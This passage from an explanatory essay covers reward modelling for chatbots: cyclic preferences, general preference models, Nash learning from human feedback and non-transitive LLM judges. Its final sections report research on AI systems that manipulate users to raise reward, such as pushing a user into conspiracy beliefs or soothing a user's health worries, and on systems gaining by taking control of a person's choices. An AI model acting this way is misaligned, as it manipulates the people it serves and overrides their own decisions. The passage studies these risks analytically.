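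This caution works because harmful answers score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. It could make the Pell Grant problem worse, since information that matters greatly to some students and bores the rest also gets a wide range of scores. A developer still has to find out why people disagree before deciding what to do about it.

### Scores that can go round in a circle

A reward model loses a cycle because it gives each answer only one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each answer several. With two numbers per answer, the preference for A over B is

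s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

where (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the numbers for A and B. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns s into the chance that A wins. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s.

If the second number is 1 for every answer, s is a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. But the answers can also lie around a circle. If A is at (0.894, 0), B at (−0.447, 0.775) and C at (−0.447, −0.775), s is 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model reproduces the two-in-three cycle exactly. With enough dimensions, it can represent any pattern of preferences.

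Other models can represent cycles by processing both answers together, but they have to do this for every pair, and a hundred answers form 4,950 pairs. The general preference model processes each answer once and then combines the resulting numbers, so its main computation grows in proportion to the number of answers, as with an ordinary reward model.

Zhang and colleagues constructed four sets of cyclic preferences from the UltraFeedback data. In one set, instruction-following beat honesty, honesty beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat instruction-following. Their model predicted every comparison correctly in all four sets, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. Any ranking must get at least one comparison in a cycle of three wrong, so a Bradley-Terry model could get at most 67% right over whole cycles. It came close to that limit in three of the sets, although the researchers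 describe the Bradley-Terry results as no better than guessing.

The benefit on ordinary data is less clear. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. These gains don't show that people's preferences were cyclic, because extra numbers may help a model in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots with both kinds of model and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their answers with its own. In all 12 comparisons, the chatbot trained with the general preference model had the higher win rate. It also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,969. After a correction for length, it had the lower win rate in 10 of the 12. Training with the general preference model may therefore have made the answers longer more than it made them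 better.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a related approach, explicitly separating preferences into a ranking and a cyclic part, much as HodgeRank did with the job-seeker's answers.

### Training towards a mixture of answers

Even when a model represents the cycle, the developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say, because people prefer some other answer to each one in the cycle. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time.

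In the example, the chatbot gives each answer one time in three. Suppose a rival always gives A. It ties when the chatbot also gives A, wins two-thirds of the time against B and wins one-third of the time against C. Its average win rate is

(1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2.

The same is true of B and C, so no rival wins more often than it loses. A chatbot that always gave A would lose to C two times in three.

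A mixture makes more sense for a chatbot that answers many people than for the job-seeker's single choice. It also changes less when opinion shifts slightly. Suppose 34% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 33% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 33% rank them C, A, B. A then gets the highest reward by a tiny margin, so strong training on a Bradley-Terry model pushes the chatbot towards always giving A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If one percentage point moves from the first group to the last, the same training should make the chatbot switch entirely to C. The Nash solution hardly changes, giving each answer between 32% and 34% of the time in both cases. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

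But it does so only on average. Someone who hates C is as likely to get it as someone who loves it. If the developer could find out which group each user belongs to, he could give everyone their favourite answer, which would be better than any lottery.

Finding the equilibrium can also be difficult. A chatbot trained to beat an opponent that always gives A will learn to give C. One trained to beat that chatbot will learn B, and the next will return to A. Munos and colleagues avoid this cycle by having the chatbot compete against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that a simplified version of their algorithm reaches the equilibrium of a game that also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from the original. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that training a chatbot against itself may be unstable and presents a more stable algorithm.

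Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred their best model's summaries to those of an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time. With more of the model's original version in the blend, the figure fell as low as 28.4%. The researchers say the experiment doesn't show that their method is better, partly because the two methods used different learned models of people's preferences, which may not have been equally good.

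### How often judges give cyclic answers

These methods are worth using only if cycles are common in real feedback. Zhang and colleagues constructed their cycles, and Munos and colleagues used hypothetical ones, so neither shows how often people produce them.

The evidence is more direct for language models that judge answers in place of people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo gave some cyclic judgements in all four settings tested, and generally more when the chatbots it compared were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave more of them in every setting. The researchers suspect that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and relied mostly on biases. According to *ELSPR* (2025), an earlier attempt to reduce the problem with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

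Both judges are old models by 2026 standards, and more capable models may be more consistent. Noise should also produce some cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three comparisons would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so cycles should be more common when the answers are hard to tell apart.

The earlier experiments suggest that lasting cycles within one human rater's preferences are uncommon unless someone designs the options to produce them. Cycles in a group's combined judgements may be more common, because some mixtures of rankings produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. To measure these group cycles, a developer would have to collect at least three answers to the same prompt and have the same group compare every pair, preferably more than once. Datasets with only two answers per prompt can't contain such a cycle.

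A developer who finds a cycle in human preferences needs to know its source before trying to preserve it. The cycle may arise because people want different things, and a model that ignores it would then misrepresent them. But if it comes from bias in the judges, a model that reproduces the cycle also reproduces the bias.

### Preferences that the system can change

These methods all treat people's preferences as something for the system to learn, but the system may also change them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which recommendations affect what people do, which then affects what they like.

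Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the user's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one gets a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total reward by the third round, so a system that maximises the rewards Bob gives at the time will convert him.

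A system could keep using Bob's original reward function. It would then leave him alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, it would try to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a system introducing Bob to exercise, an influence many people would want to continue.

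Stable weights would help if the system could change Bob's choices but not his weights. Suppose he cares about the truth and wants more conspiracy videos only because the first one convinced him. His weight on truth has not changed. A system that used this weight, and scored the videos by the facts instead of by Bob's opinion of them, would gain nothing by deceiving him.

But the system may be able to change the weights too. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about health, and she ends up content with an unhealthy diet. In the additive model, her weight on health has fallen. Using her new weight means training rewards the assistant for having changed her, but an assistant that uses the old one will keep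 refusing her junk food even if she has changed her mind for good reasons of her own.

Weights that stay the same for weeks may still change when someone tries to influence them. The kidney studies compared prediction errors across sessions in which nobody was trying to change the participants' minds, and the experiments on arbitrary starting numbers suggest that even a brief suggestion can change a weight. A developer could test whether weights resist an assistant's influence by randomly assigning some people to use the assistant for several months and others to go without it. If the two groups' weights then differed, the assistant would have changed them.

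Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises a person's preferences can gain by taking control when she doesn't act perfectly on them. This problem would remain even if the weights were correct and resistant. In the earlier example, the job-seeker's weights put job A 4 points ahead of job B, but she chooses B about 40% of the time. A system that always chose A for her would gain 1.6 points on average. She may prefer to decide for herself, but the system will ignore that preference unless the calculation includes it.

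Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Alice might accept a change that came from reading new medical evidence but not one that came from an assistant trying to keep her satisfied. A developer could ask her which kinds of change she would accept and judge later changes by her answer. But the assistant might influence these preferences too, so the developer would have to ask before she started using it and decide when she could revise her answer.
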